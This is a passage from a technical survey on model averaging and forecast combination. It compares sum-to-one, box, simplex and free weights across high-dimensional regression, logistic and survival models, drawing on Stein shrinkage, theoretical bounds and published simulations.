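Small regressions avoid the perfect fit, but the predictors they omit act as extra noise, because predictors that are independent in the population are still slightly correlated in the sample. Suppose there are 100 observations and ten groups of five independent normal predictors, with each group contributing a signal of 0.2 per observation. With σ² = 1, each small regression has an effective noise variance of 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8. The best free weights fall from about 0.8 to 0.57 and sum to 5.7. The forecast error in excess of σ² is 0.85 with these weights, 1.63 with the best sum-to-one weights and 1.02 for the full regression, so adding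 up small regressions can beat the full regression even when the full regression is available.

### Ando and Li's method for linear regression

Ando and Li (2014), in *A Model-Averaging Approach for High-Dimensional Regression*, turned the idea into a method for data with more predictors than observations.

1. Rank the predictors by the absolute value of their marginal correlation with the outcome, which ignores all the other predictors.
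2. Divide the ranked list into M + 1 groups and discard the last, whose correlations are closest to zero.
3. Fit one least-squares regression to each remaining group. Every group must have fewer predictors than there are observations.
4. Choose box weights that minimise the squared delete-one prediction errors, using quadratic programming.

The analyst should first subtract the means from the outcome and predictors. Otherwise, if average demand is 100 and ten regressions each have an intercept, giving each regression a weight of 0.8 would produce a demand forecast of about 800.

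The ranking step can miss important predictors. In the income and price example, each predictor has only a weak marginal correlation with demand, so the method might discard both. Pan raised this general objection, and Cheng and Cheng noted in *Enhancing Multi-model Inference with Natural Selection* (2019) that such lists have no statistical guarantee of quality.

Ando and Li proved that the estimated weights are asymptotically loss optimal over the box. The theorem requires errors with 4κ bounded moments for some fixed integer κ, leverages at most proportional to k_m/n, and candidates whose size grows no faster than n^(3/4). Its most demanding condition can be written as

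M^(2 + 1/κ) √n / ξ → 0,

where ξ is the oracle risk of the box, summed over all observations. Even with a fixed number of candidates, ξ must grow faster than √n. The ten orthogonal groups do not meet this condition, because together they capture the whole mean and their oracle risk stays at or below 50 however large the sample is.

For comparison, Zhang's condition for simplex weights on linear regressions was M²/ξ → 0. With ten candidates, 10,000 observations and a large κ, the benchmark for ξ is about 10,000 under Ando and Li's condition and 100 under Zhang's. These numbers are not exact thresholds, and part of the difference may come from the method of proof. In 2017, Ando and Li confirmed that their condition on M could be weaker for simplex weights.

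They defended the condition by pointing out that high-dimensional regression is difficult. The best achievable summed error does grow faster than √n for a general smooth function of more than four predictors, but this argument does not apply to a linear mean that depends on only a few predictors.

### Testing the method on new data

One of the 2014 simulation designs, which Pan reused, has 50 observations and 2,000 predictors. Every fortieth predictor is relevant, for a total of 50. The correlation between predictors i and j is 0.6^|i−j|, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.2. Other versions use 100 observations, uncorrelated predictors or much noisier outcomes. Ando and Li reported advantages over the lasso, group lasso, forward regression and model averages with AIC or BIC weights, among other methods.

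Pan objected that error was measured on the same data used to fit the models. This matters a great deal when there are more predictors than observations. A method that simply repeats each observed outcome can't forecast a new one, yet its average squared error in estimating the means of the observed outcomes is σ², which is only 0.04 in this design.

Pan therefore ran another simulation with 1,000 new observations for testing. It covered 54 combinations of sample size, number of predictors, number of relevant predictors and noise, with independent predictors. Pan chose box and simplex weights for the same candidates, using the delete-one criterion for both. Box weights had a lower average error than simplex weights in only 10 of the 54 combinations. The table shows four of them, and adds the expected error of always predicting zero.

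| Observations | Predictors | Relevant | Error standard deviation | Box | Simplex | Predicting zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 0.1 | 8.06 | 8.54 | 11.12 |
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 1 | 9.27 | 9.72 | 12.11 |
| 200 | 500 | 100 | 2 | 13.25 | 13.08 | 15.11 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 20 | 2 | 7.28 | 6.49 | 6.22 |

The box won only when at least 50 predictors mattered and the errors had a standard deviation of 0.1 or 1. Nine of its ten wins came with 200 observations. This fits the oracle calculation, since adding up groups is most useful when each has a strong signal. In the last row of the table, both averages do worse than predicting zero, but the simplex average has the smaller error. When the candidates use separate groups and all the data have mean zero, the sum rule limits the size of the forecast, which helps if most of the fitted signal is noise.

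The ranking step probably also made the box weights too large. Delete-one cross-validation refits each regression without observation i, but Ando and Li's ranking has already used y_i. Useless predictors that happen to be correlated with the outcome in the sample therefore perform better in cross-validation than they will on new data. The simplex limits their total weight. Ando and Li's optimality theorem assumes the groups are given, so it does not address this problem.

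Pan also applied the method to data on riboflavin (vitamin B2) production by bacteria, with 71 samples and 4,088 genes. He repeatedly fitted the models to 50 samples and tested them on the other 21, using a random subset of the genes each time.

| Method | Mean squared test error, 500 genes | Mean squared test error, 1,000 genes |
|---|---|---|
| Ando and Li's method | 1.29 | 1.71 |
| Lasso | 0.48 | 0.38 |
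| Pan's method | 0.37 | 0.32 |

Pan's method uses simplex weights, but it also forms its groups from the lasso's coefficients, so the weights may account for only part of the difference.

### Binary outcomes and other generalised linear models

In 2017, Ando and Li extended their method to generalised linear models. For logistic regression, which predicts yes-or-no outcomes, the method averages the candidates' predicted log-odds and converts the result into a probability. The weights maximise the delete-one log-likelihood,

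Σ_i [y_iη̃_i(w) − log(1 + exp(η̃_i(w)))],

where η̃_i(w) is the weighted sum of the log-odds that the candidates predict for observation i when fitted without it. The optimality theorem uses Kullback–Leibler loss, a measure of the distance between probability distributions, in place of squared error. Its other conditions are similar to those for linear regression, but its limit on the size of the candidates is slightly stricter. Ando and Li added that the theorem could also cover weights between −1 and 1, although the best weights in their simulations were positive.

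Adding groups may matter even more in logistic regression than in linear regression. When a logistic regression omits important predictors, the coefficients of the others shrink towards zero, even if all the predictors are independent. The best weight on a small regression can then be above 1, which the box does not allow.

The simulations had 40 relevant predictors with standard normal coefficients, or 70 in setting (e), where the analyst could not observe 20 of them. One version of the method used ten models with five predictors each; in another, cross-validation determined the number and size of the models. The table gives the mean squared error in the log-odds. Predicting log-odds of zero for every observation would have an expected squared error of 40, or 70 in setting (e).

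| Setting | Observations | Predictors | Correlation of neighbours | Box, ten models | Box, chosen list | AIC weights | Lasso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | 100 | 1,000 | 0 | 20.8 | 20.7 | 29.9 | 35.6 |
| (b) | 100 | 2,000 | 0 | 25.2 | 21.0 | 29.3 | 36.4 |
| (c) | 100 | 2,000 | 0.6 | 22.8 | 20.3 | 27.8 | 32.2 |
| (d) | 200 | 4,000 | 0.9 | 22.8 | 15.9 | 29.6 | 24.9 |
| (e) | 100 | 2,000 | 0.9 | 43.0 | 35.9 | 54.6 | 57.6 |

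The box weights did much better than AIC weights, which sum to one. But this comparison does not isolate the effect of the sum rule, because no method in it combined simplex weights with the delete-one criterion. The errors were also calculated for the observations used for fitting. In setting (b), an average of 100 predictors passed a 5 per cent test for individual association with the outcome. About 98 of the 1,960 useless predictors would be expected to pass by chance, so most of the predictors available for grouping were probably noise.

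Ando and Li also predicted which clients of a Portuguese bank would subscribe to a deposit. The data had 764 clients and 37 predictors. In each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted the models to 100 clients and tested them on the other 664. The version with a chosen list had the highest median log-likelihood on the test clients, and its results varied the least. This is better evidence about prediction, but with 37 predictors and 100 observations, one could still fit a regression on all the predictors.

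### Survival data

In medical studies, some patients are still alive when observation ends, so their survival times are only partly known. In *Optimal Model Averaging Estimation in High-dimensional Censored Linear Models*, Yan and Zhao (2016) adapted the 2014 method to such data. They weighted each observed death by the inverse of the estimated probability that a patient would still be under observation at that time, so a death counts twice if this probability is one half. They used these weights to fit the candidates and compute squared delete-one errors, then chose box weights for the average. They called the result a delete-one Mallows criterion, although it has no penalty for the number of parameters.

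Yan and Zhao simulated 100 patients with 2,000 predictors, of which 50 mattered, and about 35 per cent of the survival times were incomplete. The candidates were ten regressions with ten predictors each. They compared box weights with sum-to-one weights chosen by the same criterion, with AIC and BIC weights, and with several penalised regressions, and reported that their box method performed best.

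They reported the same for 92 patients with mantle cell lymphoma, using data on 6,312 genes. They selected 80 genes, divided them into ten regressions, and repeatedly fitted these to 50 patients and tested them on the rest. However, they appear to have selected the genes using all 92 patients before splitting the data. If so, the test errors are too low, and the comparison may favour methods that put more total weight on the selected genes.

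### Simplex weights with a different list

*High-Dimensional Model Averaging via Cross-Validation* (2025) returned to simplex weights but changed the candidates. It criticised splitting the predictors into separate groups because only one candidate can then contain the most important predictors, which can cause bias even when the weights need not sum to one. Its own method first runs a lasso or similar penalised regression on all the predictors. It ranks the predictors this regression selects by the size of their coefficients, and the others by their individual association with the outcome. The top predictors go into four nested candidates, the largest with two to three times as many predictors as the initial regression selected. The remaining predictors form separate groups of ten.

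Because one candidate contains most of the important predictors, an average whose weights sum to one can include their effects in full. In the example with ten orthogonal groups, nesting the groups reduced the simplex risk from 162.5 to 41. Penalised fitting keeps the large candidates usable when they have many predictors relative to the number of observations.

The simplex also has a theoretical advantage when the list of candidates is very long. It limits the sum of the absolute weights to one, much as the lasso limits the sum of its absolute coefficients. This helps explain why the optimality result for this method allows more candidates than observations, whereas Ando and Li's result requires the number of candidates to grow more slowly than n^(1/4).

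In simulations with new test data, this method had a lower average error than Ando and Li's in all 24 linear settings. Some of the reported errors are well below the stated noise variance of 0.25, so their ranking is more informative than their size. For logistic regression, the table gives the average negative log-likelihood in two settings with 100 observations and 2,000 predictors, 20 of them relevant. The settings differ only in how the predictors are correlated. Lower scores are better, and giving every outcome a probability of one half would score 0.693.

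| Correlation between predictors | Ando and Li's method | Lasso | Simplex average of lasso fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declines gradually with distance | 0.819 | 0.394 | 0.388 |
| Between immediate neighbours only | 1.006 | 0.461 | 0.460 |

Ando and Li's method did worse than a coin toss in both settings, so many of its predicted probabilities must have been far too close to 0 or 1. The simplex average was only slightly better than the lasso alone. The simplex average also differs from Ando and Li's method in its ranking, candidates and use of penalties, so these results do not show how much of its improvement over that method is due to the sum rule.

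## What does it cost to estimate weights without the constraint?

An oracle that knows the true mean never does worse by dropping the constraint that the weights sum to one. A forecaster has to estimate the weights from noisy data, and dropping the constraint adds estimation error that offsets part of the oracle's gain and sometimes exceeds it. For nested candidate models with normal errors, this added error has an exact formula.

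### Free Mallows weights as shrinkage

Write y_m = D_m y for the part of the outcomes that lies in block m, and d_m for the number of predictors in that block. Peng rewrote the Mallows criterion in cumulative weights:

C = Σ [‖y_m‖²(1 − γ_m)² + 2σ²d_mγ_m] + ‖(I − P_M)y‖².

Each γ_m appears in only one term, so free weights minimise the criterion block by block:

γ_m = 1 − d_mσ²/‖y_m‖².

In the eight-month electricity example, ‖y_m‖² is 8 for weather and 2 for factories. With σ² = 1, the factors are ⅞ and ½, which match the free weights found earlier.

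This is a Stein-type estimator. Charles Stein showed in 1956 that when three or more normal means are estimated together, some other estimator always has lower expected total squared error than the raw data. The version he and James published in 1961 multiplies the data by 1 − (d − 2)σ²/‖y‖². The Mallows criterion replaces d − 2 with d, so it shrinks slightly more.

If ‖y_m‖² is below d_mσ², the factor is negative and the average reverses the sign of the block's estimated contribution. Setting negative factors to zero avoids this and gives the best choice in Peng's relaxed set, where every γ_m lies between 0 and 1.

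### The expected loss in one block

Take a single block with d coefficients and drop the subscript. In d coordinates, y = θ + e, where θ is the true contribution, with ‖θ‖² equal to the signal a, and e is the noise. The error of the shrunken estimate is e − dσ²y/‖y‖². Its expected squared length is

dσ² − 2dσ²E(e′y/‖y‖²) + d²σ⁴E(1/‖y‖²).

Stein's lemma gives the middle term. For normal errors and a smooth function g, E(e′g(y)) is σ² times the expected sum of the derivatives ∂g_i/∂y_i. Here g(y) = y/‖y‖², and the derivatives add up to (d − 2)/‖y‖². For d of at least 3, the expected loss is therefore

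dσ² − d(d − 4)σ⁴E(1/‖y‖²).

The first term is the risk of keeping the block in full. Shrinkage without truncation therefore reduces the risk only if the block has more than four coefficients. With four it leaves the risk unchanged, and with three it increases the risk, whatever the signal. With one or two coefficients, E(1/‖y‖²) and the risk are both infinite, because a value of ‖y‖ near zero produces a very large negative factor.

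### How much of the oracle gain survives

In the earlier three-block example, the smallest candidate had five coefficients, a signal of 20 and σ² = 1. Dropping the sum rule lowered the oracle risk of that block from 5 to 4, a gain of 1.0. For normal errors with σ² = 1,

E(1/‖y‖²) = E[1/(d − 2 + 2K)],

where K has a Poisson distribution with mean a/2. With d = 5 and a = 20 this is 0.0473, so the expected loss falls by only 5 × 0.0473 = 0.24. Truncation at zero matters in about 0.2 per cent of samples and raises the gain to 0.25.

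When the signal is strong, E(1/‖y‖²) is close to 1/a. The oracle gain is then about d²σ⁴/a and the gain with estimated weights is about d(d − 4)σ⁴/a, so the forecaster keeps roughly 1 − 4/d of the oracle gain. The table gives exact values for smallest candidates of different sizes, each with a signal four times its variance. These values use weights truncated at zero and σ² = 1.

| Coefficients in the smallest candidate | Oracle gain from dropping the sum rule | Gain with Mallows weights |
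|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | −0.45 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.19 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 10 | 2.00 | 1.30 |
| 20 | 4.00 | 3.32 |

The first row is the common case in which the smallest candidate has only an intercept. Freeing its weight raises the expected loss from 1 to 1.45, even with truncation. If the signal is zero, freeing the weight lowers the loss to 0.33, but an intercept usually has a very strong signal. With average demand of 100 and 50 observations, the oracle gain was 0.000002 and estimating the factor raises the expected loss by about 0.000006, both too small to matter in practice.

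Every extra factor adds a similar cost, so a shorter list can beat a longer one that has a lower oracle risk. For the three-block example, with signals of 20, 5 and 20, the formula for untruncated weights gives:

| Weights and candidates | Oracle risk | Expected loss with Mallows weights |
|---|---|---|
| Largest candidate alone | 15 | 15 |
| Sum-to-one, all three | 11.5 | 14.02 |
| Free, all three | 10.5 | 13.78 |
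| Sum-to-one, smallest and largest only | 12.14 | 13.09 |
| Free, smallest and largest only | 11.14 | 12.85 |

Removing the middle candidate merges the second and third blocks into a single block of ten predictors. This raises the oracle risk by 0.64 but lowers the expected loss by 0.93, whether or not the weights must sum to one. Dropping the sum-to-one constraint lowers the expected loss by 0.24, with or without the middle candidate.

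### Groups of four

The same calculation underlies a practical rule for simplex weights. Hansen (2014), in *Model averaging, asymptotic risk, and regressor groups*, showed that with equal error variances, Mallows averaging beats the full regression whatever the true coefficients if each candidate adds at least four predictors to the one before. The predictors can be in any order. The result is exact for normal errors with a known variance, and it holds in large samples for other errors if the coefficients shrink in proportion to 1/√n.

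Blocks of four are enough here because simplex weights cannot make a shrinkage factor negative, whereas untruncated shrinkage needs blocks of five. With two candidates, the average is exactly the truncated Stein-type estimator, and Hansen noted that the condition is then also necessary, since blocks of three fail. It is unclear whether the condition is necessary with more than two candidates.

Groups must be larger when the error variances are unequal. If r is the ratio of the largest error variance to the smallest, his condition for the ordinary Mallows penalty is that r is below 2 and each group has at least 4r/(2 − r) predictors, which is 12 when r = 1.5. With Liu and Okui's robust penalty, each group needs only 4r predictors, or six for the same r.

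Hansen's condition does not restrict the smallest candidate, because simplex weights do not shrink its coefficients. Dropping the requirement that the weights sum to one amounts to adding a candidate that predicts zero, so the regressors in the original smallest candidate become a group that must also meet the condition. If that candidate contains only an intercept, the group has one regressor and fails the condition.

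In Hansen's simulations with 12 predictors and an intercept, averaging all 13 nested regressions sometimes had a higher mean squared error than the full regression. A grouped average, using only the regressions with 0, 4, 8 and 12 predictors, never did, and it beat averaging all 13 in most settings. When he reversed the order of the predictors, the grouped average still beat the full regression and did about as well as shrinking the full regression towards the intercept. The guarantee of beating the full regression did not hold in autoregressions with short samples and very persistent outcomes, where the large-sample approximation is poor.

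### Bounds for the relaxed weights

Peng turned the single-block formula into a bound for a whole list. The average of 1/‖y‖² is at least 1 divided by the average of ‖y‖², which is a + s, where s = dσ² is the block's variance. For a block of four or more predictors, the expected loss with truncated weights is therefore at most

as/(a + s) + 4σ² · s/(a + s).

The first part is the oracle risk of the block, and the second is at most 4σ². Adding up the M blocks gives Peng's result,

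E[L(ŵ)] ≤ R_free + 4Mσ²,

for normal errors and a known σ². In the three-block example this allows a loss of 22.5, worse than the full regression's 15, so the bound is too loose to settle anything there. The version before rounding up to 4σ² gives 14.1, close to the exact 13.78.

The extra term grows with the number of blocks, and part of this growth reflects actual loss. When σ² = 1, a useless block of four predictors has an oracle risk of zero but an expected loss of 0.54 with truncated weights. A list with 2,500 such blocks would have an expected loss of about 1,350.

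To reduce this cost, Peng made the shrinkage slightly heavier:

γ_m = max{1 − (1 + φ_m)d_mσ²/‖y_m‖², 0},

where φ_m is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for larger blocks. A typical choice is φ_m = d_m^(−τ), with τ between 0 and ½. He proved that

E[L(ŵ)] ≤ (1 + φ̄)R_free + 8cσ²,

where φ̄ is the largest value of 2φ_m + 16/(d_mφ_m). The theorem has two conditions. Each block needs at least 4/(1 − φ_m) predictors, and the sum over all blocks of

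exp{−d_mφ_m²/[16(1 + 2√φ_m)²]}

must not exceed the constant c. The second condition forces the blocks to grow along a lengthening list. The extra term then no longer grows with M, and the weights are asymptotically optimal over the relaxed set if R_free grows without limit.

The factor multiplying R_free approaches 1 slowly. With τ = ⅓, a block of 1,000 predictors has φ_m = 0.1 and contributes 0.36 to the maximum, while a block of 100 contributes 1.17. If the smallest block has 100 predictors, the theorem allows a loss of more than twice the oracle risk.

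Peng's simulations compared this method with ordinary simplex Mallows averaging on the same list of candidates. The first block had about log n predictors, and later blocks were generally larger. The table shows each method's average loss divided by the lowest risk that simplex weights could achieve on that list.

| Coefficients | Observations | Simplex | Relaxed with extra shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
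| 1/j | 100 | 1.19 | 1.31 |
| 1/j | 1,000 | 1.11 | 1.18 |
| exp(−j) | 100 | 1.49 | 1.16 |
| exp(−j) | 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.24 |
| 1/j in reverse order | 100 | 1.03 | 1.11 |
| 1/j in reverse order | 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.99 |

With coefficients 1/j in the right order, the relaxed weights have almost nothing to gain and add more estimation error. They do better with exp(−j) and 100 observations, probably because the extra shrinkage removes useless blocks more often. Negative weights should help most when the order is reversed, yet the best result in any reversed setting was only 1.5 per cent below the simplex oracle. Peng attributed this to the list of candidates. Its later blocks are large, so in reverse order the few important predictors share a block with many useless ones, and a single shrinkage factor applies to them all.

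A variant that starts with much smaller blocks is asymptotically optimal for a wider range of coefficients. But with coefficients exp(−j^1.5), its loss was more than 14 times the oracle risk at the smallest sample size and still about 2.5 times at 1,500 observations. Peng concluded that asymptotic optimality should not be the only reason for choosing a method.

### Similar candidates and extreme weights

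Truncating the cumulative weights is possible only when the candidates are nested. For a general list, the free solution is (F′F)⁻¹(F′y − σ²k), and its weak point is the inverse. Suppose two past forecasts each have a squared length of 100 over 50 months, and their inner product is 99. Then

F′F = [100, 99; 99, 100],

which has eigenvalues of 199 and 1. The large eigenvalue belongs to the total of the two weights and the small one to their difference. In a regression of y on these forecasts with σ = 1, the total has a standard error of 0.10 and the difference one of 1.41. If the best weights are (½, ½), an estimate of (1.21, −0.21) is therefore only one standard error away.

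Such weights do little harm in the sample, because the two forecasts typically differ by only 0.2. The change in weights then moves the combined forecast by 0.14. But in a new month when the forecasts differ by 2, the same change moves the combined forecast by 1.4.

In-sample fits add a second problem, because the inverse also multiplies the Mallows penalty σ²k. Suppose a larger nested candidate adds four predictors that change the fit by a squared length of only 0.5. With σ² = 1, the unconstrained factor on the added block is 1 − 4/0.5 = −7. If the first block's factor is 0.9, the smaller candidate gets a weight of 7.9 and the larger one gets −7. The average then subtracts seven times the added predictors' estimated contribution, which amounts to a squared length of 24.5. Keeping these predictors in full would add an expected squared error of only 4.

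The sum rule prevents neither problem, because it leaves the difference between the weights free.

### A ridge penalty on the weights

Zhu and Zou (2023), in *Stability and L2-penalty in Model Averaging*, left the weights free and penalised their squares instead. They added λw′w to the Mallows and jackknife criteria, with λ > 0. The solutions are

w = (F′F + λI)⁻¹(F′y − σ²k) for Mallows, and

w = (F̃′F̃ + λI)⁻¹F̃′y for the jackknife,

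where F̃ holds the delete-one predictions. This is ridge regression applied to the weights. It keeps λ as a floor under the eigenvalues, so that none is close to zero. With λ = 5 in the example of two similar forecasts, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.41 to 0.24. The penalty also pulls the total towards zero rather than one, but here only from 1 to 0.975.

To choose λ, Zhu and Zou try 100 equally spaced values from 0 to M log n and compare their errors by ten-fold cross-validation. They keep the best 50 values and average the resulting weight vectors, giving each a share proportional to exp(−E/2), where E is its total squared error.

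One of their theorems concerns the distance between the estimated weights and the free weights that minimise the forecast error for the given fits. Some positive λ always reduces the sum of a variance term and a squared bias term in that distance. The theorem leaves out the cross term between these two terms, and the best λ depends on unknown quantities. It also concerns errors in the weights, which can be large even when the forecast error is small.

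Their main result is about stability, meaning that replacing one observation changes the average error little. They used it to prove that the expected squared forecast error approaches the lowest that free weights can achieve, with an excess of order

K^(7/2)M^(7/2)/√n,

where K is the number of coefficients in the largest candidate. (The Mallows version has an additional factor of 1 + K²/n².) Unlike theorems that require the oracle risk to grow, this one allows a correct candidate. But it implies convergence only if KM grows more slowly than n^(1/7), which is below 4 for 10,000 observations. It also assumes that the smallest eigenvalue of F′F grows in proportion to n, which rules out the nearly identical candidates that motivated the penalty. Since λ can be as small as one likes, the theorem does not show that the penalty helps.

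The evidence for the penalty comes from simulations and data. In one set of simulations, Zhu and Zou generated outcomes from 400 predictors with declining coefficients and averaged 11 to 22 nested candidates. When the coefficients declined most slowly and there were at least 300 observations, both ridge methods beat the eight other selection and averaging methods if the predictors explained at most half of the variance. If the predictors explained more, the ridge methods did worse than all but the two BIC-based methods. When the coefficients declined fastest and the error variances were equal, the ridge methods did best however much variance the predictors explained. With 64 non-nested candidates, they again did best when the predictors explained little of the variance.

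They also predicted log hourly earnings for 526 workers in the 1976 US Current Population Survey. The table gives the mean squared test error over 200 random splits, first for nested candidates and then for 100 regressions chosen by a search over subsets.

| Workers used for fitting | Simplex Mallows, nested | Ridge Mallows, nested | Simplex Mallows, 100 subsets | Ridge Mallows, 100 subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
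| 110 | 0.169 | 0.164 | 0.158 | 0.152 |
| 210 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.148 | 0.145 |
| 320 | 0.148 | 0.146 | 0.145 | 0.142 |

The ridge version lowered the error by 1 to 4 per cent, and the ridge jackknife gave almost the same results. This shows that free weights can perform as well as simplex weights when a penalty keeps them from becoming extreme. The comparison included neither simplex weights with a ridge penalty nor free weights without a penalty, so it cannot separate the effect of dropping the sum rule from the effect of the penalty.

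### What any method must pay

The results so far apply to particular methods. Other researchers have studied the smallest excess loss that any method could achieve. The excess loss is the amount by which the expected loss exceeds the smallest loss in the weight set, for the least favourable true mean. Tsybakov (2003), in *Optimal Rates of Aggregation*, found this minimum for the best single candidate, the best convex combination and the best linear combination.

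Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp (2007), in *Aggregation for Gaussian Regression*, extended these rates to predictors with fixed values. Multiplied by n to match the summed loss used here, and leaving out constants, the price is

- M for free weights,
- M for convex weights if M is at most √n,
- √(n log(1 + M/√n)) for convex weights if M is above √n,
- log M for choosing one candidate.

Free weights therefore have a larger estimation error than convex weights, by more than a constant factor, only when the number of candidates is much larger than √n, which is 100 for 10,000 observations.

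| Candidates M | Free weights | Convex weights |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 155 |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 198 |

Estimating convex weights adds less error when the list of candidates is long, because an average of a few candidates can approximate the full combination. If a forecaster draws N candidates at random, with probabilities equal to the weights, and takes their simple average, the expected squared difference from the full combination is at most L²/N per observation, where L is the largest possible prediction. About √n draws are enough to make this difference small, however long the list is.

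The convex weights in Bunea and colleagues' result are non-negative and sum to at most one, so the reduction in estimation error on long candidate lists does not require a total of exactly one. Requiring the weights to sum to one would not produce this reduction if negative weights were allowed, because M − 1 weights would still have to be estimated. Box weights probably do not get the reduction either, because their total can be as large as M. If the candidates are orthogonal and their predictions are not small, each box weight has to be estimated separately, and the limits of 0 and 1 are too far apart to help much.

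These rates assume that the candidates' predictions are fixed, as they are when the forecaster fits the candidates to one sample and chooses the weights on another. Mallows averaging uses the same data for both, so the rates are only a guide for least-squares averages. Peng pointed out that the known lower bounds rely on candidates with fixed components, so they do not capture how hard it is to combine estimates that are all linear in the same y.

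Bunea and colleagues also showed that a forecaster need not choose a weight set in advance. They minimised squared residuals over free weights with a lasso penalty, proportional to

σ√((log M + log n)/n) · Σ|w_m|‖f_m‖,

where f_m holds candidate m's predictions. Apart from logarithmic factors and a multiple of the smallest loss slightly above 1, this method pays the lowest price for single, convex and free weights at the same time. The guarantee weakens when the candidates' predictions are nearly collinear. A penalty on the number of non-zero weights avoids this condition and the extra logarithms, but minimising it generally means searching over subsets of the candidates. For predictors with random values, Bunea, Tsybakov and Wegkamp, in *Aggregation and Sparsity via ℓ1 Penalized Least Squares*, proved a similar result for the lasso penalty, which is informative only if M² log M is small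 relative to n.

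## What do comparisons of forecast error show?

Forecasting experiments can show whether the oracle's gain from dropping the sum rule outweighs the added estimation error. But many experiments drop the sum rule and the ban on negative weights together. To isolate the effect of the sum rule, a comparison must keep the candidates, the criterion and the limits on individual weights the same. Comparisons of free with sum-to-one weights and of the box with the simplex both do this. Zou and colleagues made both comparisons, first in theory and then in simulations.

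### Bias and variance under each constraint

In their main theoretical results, Zou and colleagues treated the candidates' forecasts as fixed, so only the outcomes were random. Suppose the true mean in every month is a combination of the forecasts with fixed weights w_0. Regressing past outcomes on past forecasts with free weights then gives an unbiased combination. They ranked the simplex as the most biased, with the sum-to-one set and the box between it and free weights. If the true mean also includes a constant, only a regression with an intercept is unbiased. Free Mallows weights are generally biased even without a constant, because the penalty moves them away from w_0.

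The ranking of the constrained sets relies on the approximation that the expected weights in each set are about as close to w_0 as the set allows. The bias in a particular month also depends on that month's forecasts, so the ranking may not hold in every month.

The effect on variance is more definite. Let F hold the past forecasts and f the forecasts for next month. With free regression weights, the variance of the combined forecast is

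σ²f′(F′F)⁻¹f.

The sum rule lowers it by

σ²{1′(F′F)⁻¹f}² / {1′(F′F)⁻¹1},

which cannot be negative. In the earlier eight-month example with two forecasts, measured as deviations from average demand, F′F is 8 times the identity matrix. If σ = 1 and the true weights are 0.5 and 0.3, the two methods compare as follows.

| Next month's forecasts | Free: variance | Sum-to-one: variance | Sum-to-one: squared bias |
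|---|---|---|---|
| Both 1 above average | 0.25 | 0 | 0.04 |
| One 1 above, the other 1 below | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

When the forecasts agree, weights that sum to one return the common forecast, so estimating them adds no variance. When the forecasts are equally far from average in opposite directions, requiring the weights to sum to one does not affect the combination's bias or variance. The earlier calculation for this example showed that free weights would do better with 100 times as much similar data.

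Box and simplex weights generally have no formula, so Zou and colleagues derived upper bounds for their error. If μ is the mean of the next outcome, the expected squared forecast error in excess of σ² is at most

- 2μ² + 3‖f‖² for simplex weights,
- 2μ² + 3M‖f‖² for box weights.

The bound is infinite for free and sum-to-one weights. The bounds differ because the largest possible sum of squared weights is 1 in the simplex, M in the box and unlimited in the other two sets.

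An infinite upper bound means that the argument gives no guarantee, but the error can still be small. In the eight-month example, the exact excess error of the free weights is only 0.25. The finite bounds are not very informative either. If the mean and both forecasts are 100, any simplex weights forecast the mean exactly, but their bound is 80,000. The bound for the box is 140,000. The simplex's smaller upper bound is therefore weak evidence that it forecasts better.

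### Simulations that isolate the sum rule

Zou and colleagues then simulated 10,000 observations of an outcome with 42 predictors and standard normal errors. The predictors were either normal or heavy-tailed (from a t distribution with two degrees of freedom), and either correlated or not. They used four lists of candidates. One split the predictors into 11 separate groups of up to four, and another used 38 overlapping groups of three. The other two were versions of these without the last two predictors. No list included a regression on all the predictors.

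The table shows the mean squared forecast error on test data for Mallows weights. Regression weights gave almost the same results.

| Predictors | Groups | Free | Sum-to-one | Box | Simplex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Separate | 1.02 | 1.06 | 1.02 | 6.18 |
| Normal | Overlapping | 1.56 | 1.61 | 1.55 | 6.60 |
| Normal, correlated | Separate | 1.22 | 1.94 | 1.22 | 2.23 |
| Normal, correlated | Overlapping | 1.29 | 2.59 | 1.30 | 2.26 |
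| Heavy-tailed | Separate | 21.98 | 24.55 | 20.62 | 25.24 |
| Heavy-tailed | Overlapping | 484.32 | 397.04 | 22.60 | 28.66 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Separate | 5.65 | 6.63 | 5.50 | 6.17 |
| Heavy-tailed, correlated | Overlapping | 59.14 | 153.77 | 5.94 | 6.76 |

The box had an error 10 to 83 per cent lower than the simplex across all 16 combinations of predictors and lists. Free weights had a lower error than sum-to-one weights in 13 of the 16.

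These simulations strongly favour dropping the sum rule, because each candidate captures only part of the mean and 10,000 observations are available to estimate at most 38 weights. Pan's simulations of Ando and Li's method also compared the box with the simplex, but they used far fewer observations and formed the groups from the same data. In those simulations, the box beat the simplex in only 10 of 54 settings.

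In the first row, the sum rule is almost harmless if negative weights are allowed but very harmful if they are not. The earlier formula for the squared residuals of sum-to-one regressions helps to explain this. When the groups are nearly uncorrelated, free regression weights are about 1 for each of the 11 candidates. Reducing their total from 11 to 1 raises the squared residuals per observation by about

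(11 − 1)² / Σ(1/q_m),

where q_m is the mean square of candidate m's fitted values. The actual increase was only 0.03, so at least one candidate must have had a q_m of 0.0033 or less. A large negative weight on such a candidate brings the total down to one while barely changing the forecast. In the simplex, the weight has to come from useful candidates instead, and five of the 11 received none.

Zou and colleagues also tried weights whose squares sum to one. With 11 candidates, such weights can sum to as much as √11, or about 3.3. In the first row's setting, these weights gave an error of 3.85, between those of the box and the simplex.

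Unlimited weights can be dangerous when predictors are heavy-tailed. For the overlapping groups in the sixth row, the errors in the fitting sample differed greatly from those on the test data.

| Weights | Squared error in the sample | Squared error on test data |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 7.97 | 484.32 |
| Sum-to-one | 9.01 | 397.04 |
| Box | 34.42 | 22.60 |
| Simplex | 48.03 | 28.66 |

Unconstrained weights fitted the sample best but gave the largest forecast errors. Zou and colleagues attributed such results to overfitting. Requiring only that the weights sum to one reduced the errors little here. Limits on individual weights prevented the very large errors, and the box constraint sets these limits without fixing the sum of the weights.

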